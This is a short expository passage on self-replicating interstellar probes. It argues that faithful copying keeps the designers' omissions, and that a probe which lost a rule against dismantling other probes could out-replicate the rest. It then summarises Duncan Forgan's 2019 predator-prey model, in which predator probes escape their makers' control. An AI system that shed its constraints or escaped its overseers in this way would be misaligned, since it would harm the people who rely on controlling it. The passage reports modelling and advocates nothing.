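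Accurate copying also preserves the designers' omissions. If they left out a limit on where the probes may mine, every descendant would lack it. Eigen's condition doesn't protect against this, because it concerns only errors that make a probe copy itself less well. A probe that lost a rule against dismantling other probes might copy itself faster, since finished parts are easier to use than rock.

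Duncan Forgan modelled such a split in *Predator-prey behaviour in self-replicating interstellar probes* (2019), using ecologists' equations for predators and prey. In many of his solutions, large numbers of the original probes survived alongside the predators. The probes' makers would have lost control of the predators, and the remaining probes would have to defend themselves against attack by machines of the same design.
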